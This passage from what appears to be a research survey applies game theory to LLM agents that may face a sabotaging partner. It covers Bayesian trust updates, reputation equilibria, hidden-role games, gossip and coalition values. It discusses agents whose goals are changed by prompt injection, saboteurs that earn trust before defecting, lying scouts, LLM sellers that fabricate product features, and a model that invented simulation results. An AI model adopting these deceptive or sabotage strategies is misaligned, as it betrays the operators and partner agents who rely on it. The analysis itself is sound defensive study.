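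LLM agents have no fixed list of types and have to think of the possibilities themselves. In *Trilemma* (2026), five agents each represented an employee, some of whom had secrets. In 62 runs, one data scientist's agent considered whether the other data scientist might have the same secret as its own employee. One such agent wrote, "Maybe Alice also doesn't want to work with Bob!" An LLM judge found 187 points in 410 agent records where an agent came to believe that another was being untruthful. Agents can become suspicious without being prompted to, although the count doesn't measure how often they were right. The agents in the 62 runs usually reached their guess by extending their own employee's case to others, which would not help them imagine a partner with very different goals.

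### Partners that change

The proof of accurate predictions requires B's type to stay the same, but an outsider can change an LLM agent's goals through prompt injection. Suppose B completes 50 tasks as an honest partner and then becomes a saboteur with a 40% failure rate. Its good record has lowered A's log-odds that B is a saboteur by about 11, so A needs about 53 further rounds to become 95% sure of the sabotage. Without that record, A would need 17.

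A common remedy is to stop the odds from ever falling below their starting value, so that past good behaviour can't offset later bad behaviour. A then needs about 17 rounds to detect the change, whenever it comes. But every honest partner will eventually have a run of bad luck long enough to reach the limit and set off an alarm. In this example that takes at least 171 tasks on average, so A should treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

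If the partner can switch back and forth between types, the usual Bayesian update may fail completely. Albrecht and colleagues give an example with one type that always plays A and another that always plays B, where chance picks the partner's type anew each round. Once the partner has played both actions, each type has assigned zero probability to one of them, so the probabilities of both types fall to zero and the belief is undefined. Adding the probabilities that each type assigned to the observed actions, instead of multiplying them, solves this problem.

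But adding creates another problem when types behave alike. In the next example from Albrecht and colleagues, the partner always plays action A, and the alternative type plays it half the time. Multiplication correctly identifies the partner, while addition settles on a probability of two thirds for the right type. They prove that addition is reliable if the types almost never choose the same action and hardly randomise. Honest partners and saboteurs meet neither condition, because both succeed at most tasks and fail at some. With the original failure rates and prior, addition would leave agent A's belief that its partner is a saboteur at about 0.09 if the partner is one and 0.07 if it is honest.

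### Errors with a common cause

Multiplying likelihood ratios also assumes that B's results are independent given its type. If one broken server caused all three of B's failures, they count as only one failure. The likelihood ratio for the five tasks then falls from 28.4 to 4 × (2/3)² ≈ 1.8, and the posterior from 0.76 to 0.16.

Agreement between witnesses can mislead A in the same way. Suppose three agents each report that B planted a flaw, and each report on its own has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the reports are independent, they would raise A's belief from 0.1 to 0.88. If the agents are copies that always reach the same verdict, the second and third reports add no evidence, so A's belief should rise only to 0.31.

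Copies of one model often make the same mistakes. In one experiment, Anthropic asked each agent in a swarm to build something impressive. More than half chose a ray tracer (a program that renders images by following rays of light) or a compiler that can compile itself, and agents with similar projects hit similar failures even though they could talk to each other. Anthropic expects more variety in real deployments, where agents have different histories and come from different developers. Until someone measures that variety, an operator should count accusations from several copies of one model as little more than one accusation.

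### Whether LLMs update as Bayes' rule requires

An agent could have the right list of types and still update incorrectly. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov et al., 2025) compared the change in a model's log-odds with the change implied by its own likelihoods. Larger models followed Bayes' rule more closely, but every model updated too little. In the ten models listed, log-odds moved by 0.30 to 0.48 of the required amount. At 0.48, three failures in five tasks would raise A's belief to 0.36 instead of 0.76, and reaching 0.95 would take about 34 rounds instead of 17.

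This is only an illustration, because the experiment used questions on subjects such as favourite novelists and measured beliefs through word probabilities. The models had at most about 15 billion parameters and were trained only to predict text.

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) describes a task closer to the partner test. A model recommended flights to a simulated user and had to infer the user's preferences from the user's choices. After five rounds, a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly picked the right flight from three options 81% of the time. Eight LLMs, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini, scored between 37% and 58%, while people scored 47%. Most of the LLMs had barely improved since the first round.

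Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three smaller models on the Bayesian program's recommendations, including its early mistakes. The models' accuracy rose from 37–38% to 68–76%. Training on the correct answers raised it only to 53–62%, probably because the program's early guesses show a model how to act while it is still unsure, and the correct answers don't.

These models are now old, and newer ones do much better when they can reason before they answer. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) had models identify invented proteins from a series of experiments. Without reasoning, every model ended up assigning the right answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian program did. With reasoning, newer open models came close to the exact posterior, and Gemma-4-31B matched the program's performance throughout. In a harder version that required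 numerical simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up simulation results when it couldn't run code, but matched the Bayesian program when it could.

*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that models approximated Bayesian updating by default but departed from it in predictable ways, even when told to apply it.

Filbry and colleagues also found that a model's beliefs could change between conversations. When they asked about related events in separate conversations, almost every model and rule produced contradictory probabilities in more than half of the scenarios. Within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself in 10% of scenarios and Gemma-4-31B in one of 30. An agent that starts a new conversation for each task could therefore lose track of how much it trusts its partner. Filbry and colleagues recommend keeping an explicit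 record of beliefs, which would also let an operator inspect them.

An agent with correct beliefs may still make wrong decisions. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models reported well-calibrated uncertainty but didn't act on it consistently. It also describes work in which models tended to revert to their own preferences instead of using those a user had specified. An operator who tells an agent how bad it would be to wrongly exclude or wrongly trust a partner therefore can't assume that the agent will apply the resulting threshold. Ordinary code that stores the odds and compares them with the threshold would be more dependable.

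The protein test also spared the models the hardest part of the problem by giving each one the full list of hypotheses, the prior and the probability of every result. An agent with an unfamiliar partner has none of these, and first has to realise that the partner might be unreliable.

### The lying scouts

Anthropic tested whether models realise this without a warning. A listener made 10 to 15 scored decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it couldn't see. Four scripted scouts each reported on part of that world, and one lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decision. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest scout. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

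Anthropic compared the models with two simple policies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports. "Learn who lies" drops a scout once its reports have contradicted those of two others. If the listener knows that exactly one scout lies, the first contradiction leaves two suspects, each with a one-half probability of being the liar, and clears the other two scouts. If one suspect then contradicts a cleared scout, that suspect is the liar.

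Even a perfect listener needs time to see two contradictions. If the liar lies in half of the decisions, and half of its lies contradict one other scout, two contradictions take eight decisions on average, which is most of an episode. If it lies in only a fifth of the decisions, two contradictions take 20 decisions on average, which is longer than any episode, although a scout that lies so rarely also does less harm.

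As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell as low as 62%. Newer models recovered more of the performance gap between trusting everyone and learning who lies, and Anthropic found the same ordering in all four scenarios. The scripted liar didn't adapt to the listener, so the models would probably do worse against one that did.

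Weaker models may have failed to notice the contradictions, or they may have noticed them without concluding that a scout was lying. Anthropic favours the second kind of explanation, reporting that every model understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives, but that models were not disposed to act on this without prompting. Repeating the experiment with one added sentence saying that a scout may lie would test this directly. If Anthropic is right, the weaker models should improve sharply.

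A general warning to distrust other agents would be a poor remedy because, as Anthropic points out, more suspicion would help against the lying scout but hurt in the hidden-profile experiments, where a group had to believe the one member who held the decisive fact. A listener can avoid this trade-off by keeping separate odds for each source. It would discount a scout whose reports had contradicted two others, but would have no such reason to discount a colleague whose new fact didn't conflict with what anyone else had said.

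## Reputation and hidden roles when the adversary plans ahead

A good record is evidence of honesty only if a saboteur would have been less likely to produce it. When testing for sabotage, A assumed that a saboteur fails at a fixed rate, but a saboteur that knows A is keeping a record can choose to succeed as often as an honest partner. The likelihood ratio of a success is then 1, so even a hundred successes leave A's belief unchanged.

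A saboteur usually has to give something up to fake a record. *Adversarial Decision-Making in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Ralston and colleagues, 2025) adds this loss to Wald's sequential test. In the model, an agent performing a task knows that an opponent is watching its movements and computing a likelihood ratio. The agent accepts a worse result on the task to push that ratio towards a false conclusion. The opponent can respond by misleading the agent about which pattern would deceive it, so that the agent exposes itself when it attempts the deception.

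### A small chance of a committed type

Reputation models describe when accepting such a loss is worthwhile. The best-known one builds on Reinhard Selten's chain-store game, in which N firms decide in turn whether to enter a monopolist's market. A firm earns 0 if it stays out, b if it enters and the monopolist gives way, and b − 1 if it enters and the monopolist fights, where b is between 0 and 1. The monopolist earns −1 if it fights, 0 if it gives way, and more than 1 if the firm stays out.

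Backward induction rules out fighting the first few firms to deter the rest, even though the strategy looks sensible. In the last round the monopolist has no later firms to deter, so it has no reason to fight, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, added a small probability p that the monopolist enjoys fighting and always fights. An ordinary monopolist now has a reason to imitate this type, because giving way once would reveal what it is and every later firm would enter. A firm with n rounds left, including its own, stays out if

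p > bⁿ.

With b = 1/2 and p = 0.001, every firm stays out as long as ten or more rounds remain.

The exponent n comes from Bayes' rule. A firm enters only if it thinks the chance of a fight is b or less. If the monopolist then fights, the firms' belief that it is the fighting type rises from p to at least p/b. With b = 1/2, each such fight at least doubles that probability, which can happen only a few times before it reaches 1. So only the last few firms can have a reason to enter.

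In a companion article, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts explored the same effect in richer models. Milgrom also pointed out that the monopolist may still fight to protect its reputation when every firm knows the monopolist is ordinary but isn't sure that the others know.

Reputation also explains how players can cooperate even when they know which round is the last. *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (1993) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which one player has a small chance of being able to play only tit-for-tat. Such players have little direct effect, but they matter because many others pretend to be like them.

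### A saboteur that delivers first

The same reasoning applies to a saboteur that imitates an honest partner. Suppose B does one task for each of five agents in turn, and each agent sees B's full record. As before, an agent earns 3 by building on sound work, −3 by building on sabotaged work, and 1 by working alone. It therefore trusts B if the chance of sound work is at least two thirds.

With probability 0.5, B is honest and always delivers sound work. Otherwise it is a saboteur, which earns 4 if it sabotages a task, 1 if it delivers sound work, and 0 if an agent doesn't trust it. Sound work earns it 1 because being trusted gives it access to the repository. One act of sabotage reveals its type, and no agent trusts it again.

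In the last task a saboteur has no reputation left to protect, so it sabotages. The fifth agent trusts B only if it is at least two thirds sure that B is honest. With n tasks left, the required belief falls to (2/3)ⁿ, just as it fell to bⁿ for the monopolist. Working back from the end gives this equilibrium:

| Task | Belief that B is honest | A saboteur delivers | Chance of sound work |
|---|---|---|---|
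| 1 to 3 | 0.50 | Always | 100% |
| 4 | 0.50 | Half the time | 75% |
| 5 | 0.67, if B has always delivered | Never | 67% |

The fifth agent earns the same whether or not it trusts B, and in equilibrium it trusts B three quarters of the time. This makes a saboteur indifferent in the fourth task between sabotaging, which earns it 4, and waiting, which earns it 1 + 0.75 × 4 = 4. The saboteur earns 7 overall, compared with 4 for sabotaging the first task.

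The agents learn nothing about B from the first three deliveries, because both types were certain to make them. Only the fourth raises their belief that B is not a saboteur. An agent that instead used the failure rates from the earlier test would put the probability that B is a saboteur at 0.16 after four successes, when the correct figure is 0.33.

Still, the first three agents are right to trust B. None of them would trust it with an isolated task, but a saboteur behaves well while it has enough to lose. Even if B had only a 10% chance of being honest, agents could trust it as long as six or more tasks remained.

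### Why rising stakes reward patience

This saboteur gained something from being trusted even when it delivered. A purely malicious one, whose payoff is the negative of the agent's, loses by doing good work. If it delivers one task and sabotages the next, which matters K times as much, it earns −3 + 3K. If it sabotages the first task and the agent then works alone, it earns 3 − K. Waiting is better only when

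−3 + 3K > 3 − K, or K > 1.5.

The malicious saboteur attacks at once if all tasks matter equally, but completes the first task if the second matters five times as much. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies this kind of relationship, in which an agent can show that it is reliable only through its actions, and describes when the agent benefits from exploiting its reputation.

An operator can use this threshold to limit how quickly the stakes rise. With these payoffs, if each task matters less than 1.5 times as much as the one before, a malicious partner gains nothing by waiting, however many tasks there are. It therefore attacks early, while little is at stake. The common practice of testing an agent on trivial tasks and then giving it full access rewards waiting, because a malicious agent gives up little by behaving well during the trial.

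### What a reputation is worth

Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium depends on a particular game with a known end. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved a more general result about a long-lived player who meets a series of opponents. It uses the Stackelberg payoff, which is the most the long-lived player could earn by publicly committing itself to one action. Manea, in *Reputation*, writes it as

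u* = max over a₁ of min over σ₂ in BR(a₁) of u₁(a₁, σ₂),

where BR(a₁) is the set of best replies to the action a₁. If opponents give some positive probability to a type that always plays the Stackelberg action, a patient player earns almost u* or more in every Nash equilibrium.

The following game shows why. B can be careful or careless, and each client can rely on B's work or check it. Each payoff pair lists B's payoff first.

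| | Client relies | Client checks |
|---|---|---|
| **B is careful** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **B is careless** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, B is careless, the client checks, and B earns 1. If B could commit to being careful, clients would rely on it and it would earn 2, its Stackelberg payoff.

Suppose clients think there is a 1% chance that B is committed to careful work, and each sees what B did in earlier rounds. A client checks only if it thinks the chance of careful work is one half or less. If B is careful in such a round, the probability clients assign to B being committed at least doubles. This can happen at most six times before clients start to rely on B. By always being careful, B can therefore secure an average of at least 2δ⁶ per round, which is 1.88 at δ = 0.99.

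A slight doubt about B's type rules out every equilibrium in which B does badly, which narrows the range of outcomes the folk theorem allows.

### Why noisy reputations fade

The argument changes if clients see only imperfect signs of B's care. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) studies this case using the payoffs above. Suppose a job turns out well 90% of the time if B was careful and 50% of the time if it was careless. If clients knew that B was an ordinary player, its average payoff could be at most 1.75 in any equilibrium, however patient it was. If clients think there is a small chance that B is committed to being careful, a patient B can expect an average payoff close to 2, measured from the start of the game.

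But the reputation doesn't last. Once clients are nearly sure that B is always careful, one bad result hardly changes their belief, so B loses almost nothing by being careless now and then. These lapses add up, and clients eventually notice. Cripps and colleagues prove that if B is an ordinary player, clients' belief that it is committed almost surely falls to zero in every equilibrium. Their main condition is that being careful is not part of an equilibrium of the single round.

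Both results can hold because they concern different periods. Levine and Fudenberg's bound applies to a sufficiently patient player's payoff over the whole game, which depends mostly on the years in which its reputation is intact. Cripps and colleagues hold the player's patience fixed and study what clients believe in the distant future.

The theorem implies that a saboteur that imitates honest work and lapses when it is safe will eventually give itself away, but an operator can't tell from the theorem how soon. Cripps and colleagues also suggest that reputations last only if something keeps renewing doubt about a player's type. With LLM agents, this can happen when a developer updates the model, a user changes the agent's instructions or an outsider injects a prompt. Each change makes the agent's past record less useful for predicting what it will do next.

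### Hidden roles

A saboteur may also have accomplices. In a hidden-role game, players are randomly and privately assigned to teams, and each must work out whom to cooperate with. Usually an informed minority, whose members know one another, faces an uninformed majority, as in the party games Werewolf and Avalon. Carminati and colleagues gave the first rigorous definition of equilibrium for hidden-role games in 2023.

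Suppose two of five agents are saboteurs. Each round, the group votes to remove one agent, and the saboteurs then disable one honest agent. The saboteurs win once they equal or outnumber the honest agents. If everyone knew the roles, the honest agents would win every time, because they would have a majority in both votes. If instead the honest agents have no evidence and all vote for whoever a public lottery picks, they win only if it picks a saboteur twice in a row, which happens with probability 2/5 × 1/3, or about 13%.

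Private messages give an honest agent another way to share evidence. Suppose it has identified a saboteur. If it announces this publicly, the saboteurs know whom to disable next. If it privately tells one of the other three agents, it has a two-thirds chance of reaching an honest one. But saboteurs can also use private messages to tell each agent a different lie.

Carminati and colleagues showed that private channels can help an honest majority much more than this. Its members can use cryptographic protocols to work out together what a trusted mediator would have told each of them. This makes the best strategies efficient to compute for games such as Avalon, although most other cases remain intractable.

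LLM agents mostly rely on conversation instead. In *AvalonBench* (2023), Light, Cai and colleagues had ChatGPT play the honest side against rule-based saboteurs. It won 22.2% of games, while rule-based players in the same position won 38.2%. That version of ChatGPT is far behind current models, so the result is weak evidence of how they would do. Win rates also combine several abilities, since an honest team can lose by missing a lie or by failing to agree on whom to remove.

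### Gossip

If two agents meet only once, neither can punish the other later, but a victim can warn others. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin et al., 2026) studies this in a donation game. In each round, a donor can give up an amount c so that its partner gains a larger amount b. The two never meet again, and in the next round the donor becomes a recipient with a new partner.

Suppose everyone refuses to help an agent that has refused before. An agent that always donates, starting as a donor, earns

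−c + δb − δ²c + δ³b − … = (δb − c) / (1 − δ²).

Refusing earns 0 now and afterwards, so donating is worthwhile when δ ≥ c/b. If the donor loses 1 by helping and the recipient gains 5, a δ of 0.2 is enough. Cooperation can't be an equilibrium at any δ if only the recipient sees what the donor did, or if everyone knows which round is last.

The proof has a gap. Under the rule Zhu and colleagues state, a donor should refuse to help a known defector, but the recipient then truthfully reports the refusal, which makes the donor a known defector too. A donor with a good reputation would rather help the defector and keep that reputation. The natural repair is for agents to excuse a refusal when the recipient had already defected, as in the "second-order" norms of older work on reputation. Even then, the equilibrium relies on recipients telling the truth when they gain nothing by it.

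In the experiments, each recipient could post a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. The table shows how often donors helped when the game had no fixed end.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
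| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

The last three figures with gossip are imprecise, with standard errors of 16 to 24 percentage points over five runs. Reasoning models followed the theory most closely. They mostly refused to help when the game had a known end, even with gossip, and generally helped more as δ rose. The prompt made this easier by telling agents to be rational and far-sighted and to ask whether a deviation would benefit them.

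When Zhu and colleagues replaced the gossip messages with just a 1 or 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents shared a convention about what the digits meant. Several models did worse even with the convention.

Zhu and colleagues also added two attackers that always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers, because they compared the gossip with their own experience and stopped helping agents that kept defecting. This is evidence that agents can resist crude collusion, but these attackers never built up a good record. Each agent also made only about four decisions as a donor, which leaves little room for a saboteur to cooperate first and defect later. An attacker with a good reputation would also be more believable when it accused others.

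### Penalties from noisy complaints

A platform can instead set the penalties itself, but it often can't check whether a complaint is true. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied markets in which LLM agents write product listings and invent features to win sales. Under competitive pressure, fabrication rates were 63% to 80% even when the agents were prompted to be honest.

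Each seller has a reputation r between 0 and 1, which recovers slowly and affects its sales. After each round, the platform observes the share of buyers who complained, D, and lowers r by

P = c(1 + λr) · max(0, D − τ).

Here c sets the overall severity of the penalty. The tolerance τ is slightly above the rate at which satisfied buyers complain by mistake, so an honest seller usually incurs no penalty. The factor 1 + λr makes the penalty harsher for trusted sellers, because buyers scrutinise them less, so each lie draws fewer complaints.

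Yang and colleagues arrived at τ = 0.075 and λ = 3.6. With c = 1, a seller with a 5% complaint rate loses nothing. At a 20% rate, a seller with reputation r = 0.5 loses 0.35 and one with r = 1 loses 0.575. This addresses the weakness that Cripps and colleagues identified, because the penalty for a lapse no longer shrinks as a seller's reputation grows.

In the simulations, honest sellers kept all their sales under the new penalty with the tolerance, and 89% without it. They kept 91% under a strong flat penalty and 96% under three standard reputation rules.

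The penalty alone barely changed how much the LLM sellers lied. They lied less only when Yang and colleagues also gave them a note after each fall in reputation, telling them to watch their ratings and sales and reconsider what might have hurt them. With a version of the note that stayed in memory, fabrication fell by about 60 percentage points for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, and by less for the two closed models: 17 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 34 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Explaining the link between lies, reputation and sales in every prompt worked less well.

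Yang and colleagues conclude that the sellers became honest out of self-interest. But a platform that sets the penalty can't also write the prompts of other people's agents, and a saboteur's owner has no reason to add the note. Without the note, the penalty mainly protects buyers by sending fewer of them to sellers with poor ratings. Even a saboteur that isn't trying to make sales then has fewer buyers to mislead.

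A seller could also try to keep complaints against it just below the tolerance. When Yang and colleagues told LLM sellers to do this, the sellers fabricated 47% to 77% of the claims they added, which put them over the tolerance. They lost their reputations but still misled 24% to 35% of buyers. A seller that calculated the limit perfectly would avoid any penalty but would mislead only about 2.3% of buyers, or 12.5% if mistaken complaints became four times as common. Newer models may come closer to that limit, which would make them harder to punish but less harmful to buyers than the sellers that exceeded it.

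## Coalitions that may contain a saboteur

A team that removes a suspected saboteur loses the work that agent would have done if it was honest, whereas a buyer who avoids a dishonest seller can usually find another seller. Cooperative game theory offers a way to weigh this loss against the damage the agent might do. It starts from what every possible group of agents could produce together, rather than from each agent's separate moves.

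### What a group produces and how it divides it

The coalition value v(S) is the total payoff that a group S can secure by working together. In Malinovskiy's five-agent example, every pair of agents that cooperate produces 5 units. A group of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which gives these values:

| Agents in the group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 5 | 15 | 30 | 50 |

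If all five work together, they have 50 units to divide. The core is the set of divisions that no subgroup could improve on by leaving. Writing xᵢ for agent i's share, a division is in the core if the shares add up to 50 and, for every subgroup S,

Σ xᵢ ≥ v(S), summing over the members of S.

An equal split of 10 each is in the core, because any four agents receive 40 together and could produce only 30 alone. If one agent instead gets 25 and the other four get 6.25 each, the split is outside the core, because those four receive 25 together and could get 30 by leaving.

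Some games have no such division. Suppose any two of three agents can do a job worth 12, and the third adds nothing. The division would have to give every pair at least 12, so the three shares would have to add up to at least 18. Only 12 is available, so the core is empty, and under any agreement some pair can do better by breaking away.

The Shapley value divides the total among the agents according to their contributions. If the agents join one at a time, an agent's Shapley value is the average amount by which the total rises when it joins, taken over all possible orders. In this example, an agent that joins after k others adds 5k units, and k is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, so each agent's value is 10. This division is in the core, but in other games the Shapley division can fall outside it, because some subgroup may still do better by leaving.

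### A saboteur that destroys a fixed share

Agent 3 is the malicious one in Malinovskiy's example. It destroys a share α of whatever its group produces, so the sabotage-adjusted value is

ṽ(S) = (1 − α)v(S) if agent 3 is in S, and ṽ(S) = v(S) if it is not.

The whole group now produces 50(1 − α). Without agent 3, the other four can produce 30, or 7.5 each. Whether they want to exclude agent 3 depends on how the group divides the total.

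Under an equal split, each agent receives 10(1 − α). Once α exceeds 0.25, this is less than the 7.5 each of the others would receive without agent 3. The Shapley value assigns part of the damage to agent 3. When agent 3 joins k others, it adds 5k units but destroys a share α of the new total. For k from 0 to 4, the new totals are 0, 5, 15, 30 and 50. The added units average 10 and the totals average 20, so agent 3's Shapley value is 10 − 20α. Each of the others receives 10 − 7.5α and prefers to exclude agent 3 once α exceeds one third.

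The core is nonempty only if α ≤ 0.4. The four agents other than agent 3 must receive at least 30 in total to stay, and the whole group produces 50(1 − α), which is less than 30 when α is above 0.4. When α is 0.4 or lower, giving each of the four 7.5 and agent 3 the remainder satisfies every subgroup.

| α | Whole group produces | Each agent, equal split | Each honest agent, Shapley | Agent 3, Shapley | Core |
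|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Not empty |
| 0.2 | 40 | 8 | 8.5 | 6 | Not empty |
| 0.3 | 35 | 7 | 7.75 | 4 | Not empty |
| 0.35 | 32.5 | 6.5 | 7.375 | 3 | Not empty |
| 0.5 | 25 | 5 | 6.25 | 0 | Empty |

At α = 0.35, for instance, the group can stay together only if agent 3 accepts 2.5 units or less. Malinovskiy similarly notes that the others might keep agent 3 if it offers side payments or finds a way to reduce α. Suppose integrity checks on agent 3's work would cut α from 0.5 to 0.2. The whole group would then produce 40 units instead of 25, which is 10 more than the other four produce without agent 3, so the checks are worth having if they use less than 10 units.

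Malinovskiy's text gives two values for the full group, 50 from the rule of 5 units per pair and 40 in an earlier passage. If the value is 40, the core is empty once α exceeds 0.25, and an equal split already fails at α = 0.0625. His conclusion that the others should exclude agent 3 at α = 0.5 holds for both values.

Now suppose that agent 3 can choose α. The group splits its output equally, measures the damage each round, and permanently expels agent 3 once the others would do better without it. Agent 3 can destroy all 50 units once, or keep α at 0.25 and destroy 12.5 in every round. If it cares only about the total damage, the slower method does more harm when

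12.5 / (1 − δ) > 50, or δ > 0.75.

If the saboteur gives up its own share, the others will tolerate an α of up to 0.4, which costs them 20 units a round. A saboteur that doesn't want the money can therefore do even more damage by forgoing it, so a group should be wary of a partner that makes up for poor results by asking for little.

### When the others don't know its type

So far the other agents have known that agent 3 is a saboteur. If they only suspect it, α becomes pd, where p is the probability that agent 3 is a saboteur and d is the share of output a saboteur would destroy. The whole group's expected output is then 50(1 − pd), and the earlier limits apply to pd. If a saboteur would destroy everything, the other four do better without agent 3 when p exceeds 0.4, or 0.25 under an equal split. If it would destroy half, these limits rise to 0.8 and 0.5. If it would destroy less than 40%,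 the group produces more with a known saboteur than without it.

This assumes that all members share one estimate of p. Georgios Chalkiadakis and Craig Boutilier dropped that assumption in 2004, when they introduced the Bayesian core. Members agree on fractions of what their group produces, because nobody knows the total in advance. Each judges an offer by its own beliefs about the others' types. An arrangement is in the Bayesian core if no set of agents could form a new group, with its own plan and fractions, in which every member expects to earn more.

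Suppose five agents share equally and a saboteur would destroy everything. Agent 1 trusts agent 3 and puts the probability p that it is a saboteur at 0.1, while agents 2, 4 and 5 put it at 0.4. Agent 1 therefore expects 9 units from the full group, and the other three expect 6 each. Agent 1 would refuse an equal share of 7.5 in a group without agent 3. But the three doubters can offer it 9.3 and keep 6.9 each, which leaves all four better off by their own estimates. The full group is therefore not in the Bayesian core. Under equal shares, the four can always find such a deal when their estimates of p average more than 0.25, even if one of them trusts agent 3.

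The group can stay together despite the same disagreement if agent 3 receives none of the output and the other four receive a quarter each. Agent 1 then expects 11.25 and the doubters expect 7.5 each, a total of 33.75, so no division of 30 could give all four more than they expect. No other group could give all its members more either.

This calculation leaves out a drawback of unpaid probation. An honest agent with a better offer elsewhere will refuse it, while a saboteur that wants access will accept, so agent 3's answer is evidence of whether it is a saboteur. If half of honest agents refuse and no saboteur does, acceptance raises p from 0.25 to 0.4.

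### Learning by working together

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier also studied agents that form groups repeatedly. After each joint task, the members use the result to update their beliefs about their partners. Agents therefore join a group partly to learn about its members, and an agent may sensibly choose a less well-known partner even if it looks slightly worse than the alternative.

In the five-agent example, suppose all four honest agents put p at 0.3, a saboteur destroys everything, and shares are equal. For a single task they should exclude agent 3, since each expects 7 with it and 7.5 without. Over many tasks, one trial settles the matter. With probability 0.7 agent 3 is honest, and each agent earns 10 per round from then on. Otherwise they lose one round's output and go back to earning 7.5. The average value per round is

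7(1 − δ) + δ(0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 7.5) = 7 + 2.25δ,

which beats 7.5 when δ is above 0.22. At δ = 0.9, a trial is worthwhile for any p up to 0.77, although the limit for a single task is 0.25.

The gap between those limits depends on the saboteur attacking during the trial, but a saboteur that is building a reputation would not attack then. The calculation also caps the loss at one round's output, which is reasonable for a spoiled report but not for a leaked password. A group that can't undo the damage should stay closer to the single-task limit.

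### Groups that agents can join and leave

The core assumes that agents can divide their output however they like. Software agents often can't pay one another, so they choose a group based only on what membership offers them. In a hedonic game, which models this case, each agent belongs to exactly one group and cares only about who else is in it.

An arrangement is Nash-stable if no agent would rather move to another group or work alone while everyone else stays put. It is individually stable if no agent can make a move it prefers without harming a member of the group it joins. It is core-stable if no set of agents would all be better off forming a new group.

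*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) gives an example with no Nash-stable arrangement. A strong agent earns 0.85 alone and a weak one earns 0.25. Together they earn about 0.32 each, because the weak agent adds no new skill but takes half the payoff. The weak agent therefore gains by joining the strong one, which then gains by leaving.

A saboteur can chase an honest agent from group to group in the same way, since the saboteur gains from access and the honest agent gains from getting away. Letting groups refuse new members stops the chase in both cases. The strong agent would veto the weak one, so staying apart is individually stable. A shared message board or an open repository has no such veto, so anyone who finds it can join.

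### How LLM agents chose their groups

Guo and colleagues then tested how LLM agents sort themselves into groups. They used six agents, two each built on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3-70B, and rated each agent's skill in mathematics, facts and logic between 0 and 1. The value of a group is the average of its best score in each skill, minus a cost of coordination:

v(S) = (average of the best scores in S) − 0.15 × |S|^1.3.

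Here |S| is the number of agents in the group, and each member's payoff is v(S)/|S|. In each round of an episode, agents said whether they wanted to move, and one could move. The episode ended when no agent wanted to move or after 30 rounds. The study included 2,400 episodes, 400 for each of six methods of choosing groups.

| Method | Episodes ending in a stable arrangement | Consistency of answers |
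|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 41.8% | 0.64 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 0.74 |
| Majority of several reasoned answers | 62.7% | 0.79 |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 0.86 |

The other two methods were random assignment, at 28.3%, and a greedy rule, at 52.1%, in which each agent joins the group that offers it the highest immediate payoff. Coalition-of-Thought is a prompt that asks the agent to consider each group's skills, gaps, likely performance and coordination costs before stating a preference. Consistency is the chance that an agent gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Stability fell as the number of agents grew, from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten.

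Guo and colleagues model imperfect agents with "ε-rational preferences", meaning that an agent reliably picks the better of two groups only when their payoffs differ by more than ε. They estimated ε at 0.14 for Claude 3, 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Llama-3. Their theorem that a stable arrangement exists requires ε to be less than half the smallest difference between payoffs. They put that difference at about 0.08, so ε would have to be below 0.04, and they acknowledge that none of the models meets this condition. The limit would be even lower under their own skill ratings, by which one GPT-4 agent would earn 0.182 with the other GPT-4 agent and 0.185 with one of the Claude agents, a difference of only 0.003.

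The larger problem is that the value formula gives no reason to form groups at all. Guo and colleagues illustrate it with three agents and compare a pair with the full group, but they leave out what each agent would earn alone. The formula gives these payoffs:

| Group | Value | Payoff per member |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 alone | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Agent 2 alone | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Agent 3 alone | 0.34 | 0.34 |
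| Agents 1 and 2 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Agents 1 and 3 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Agents 2 and 3 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| All three | 0.07 | 0.02 |

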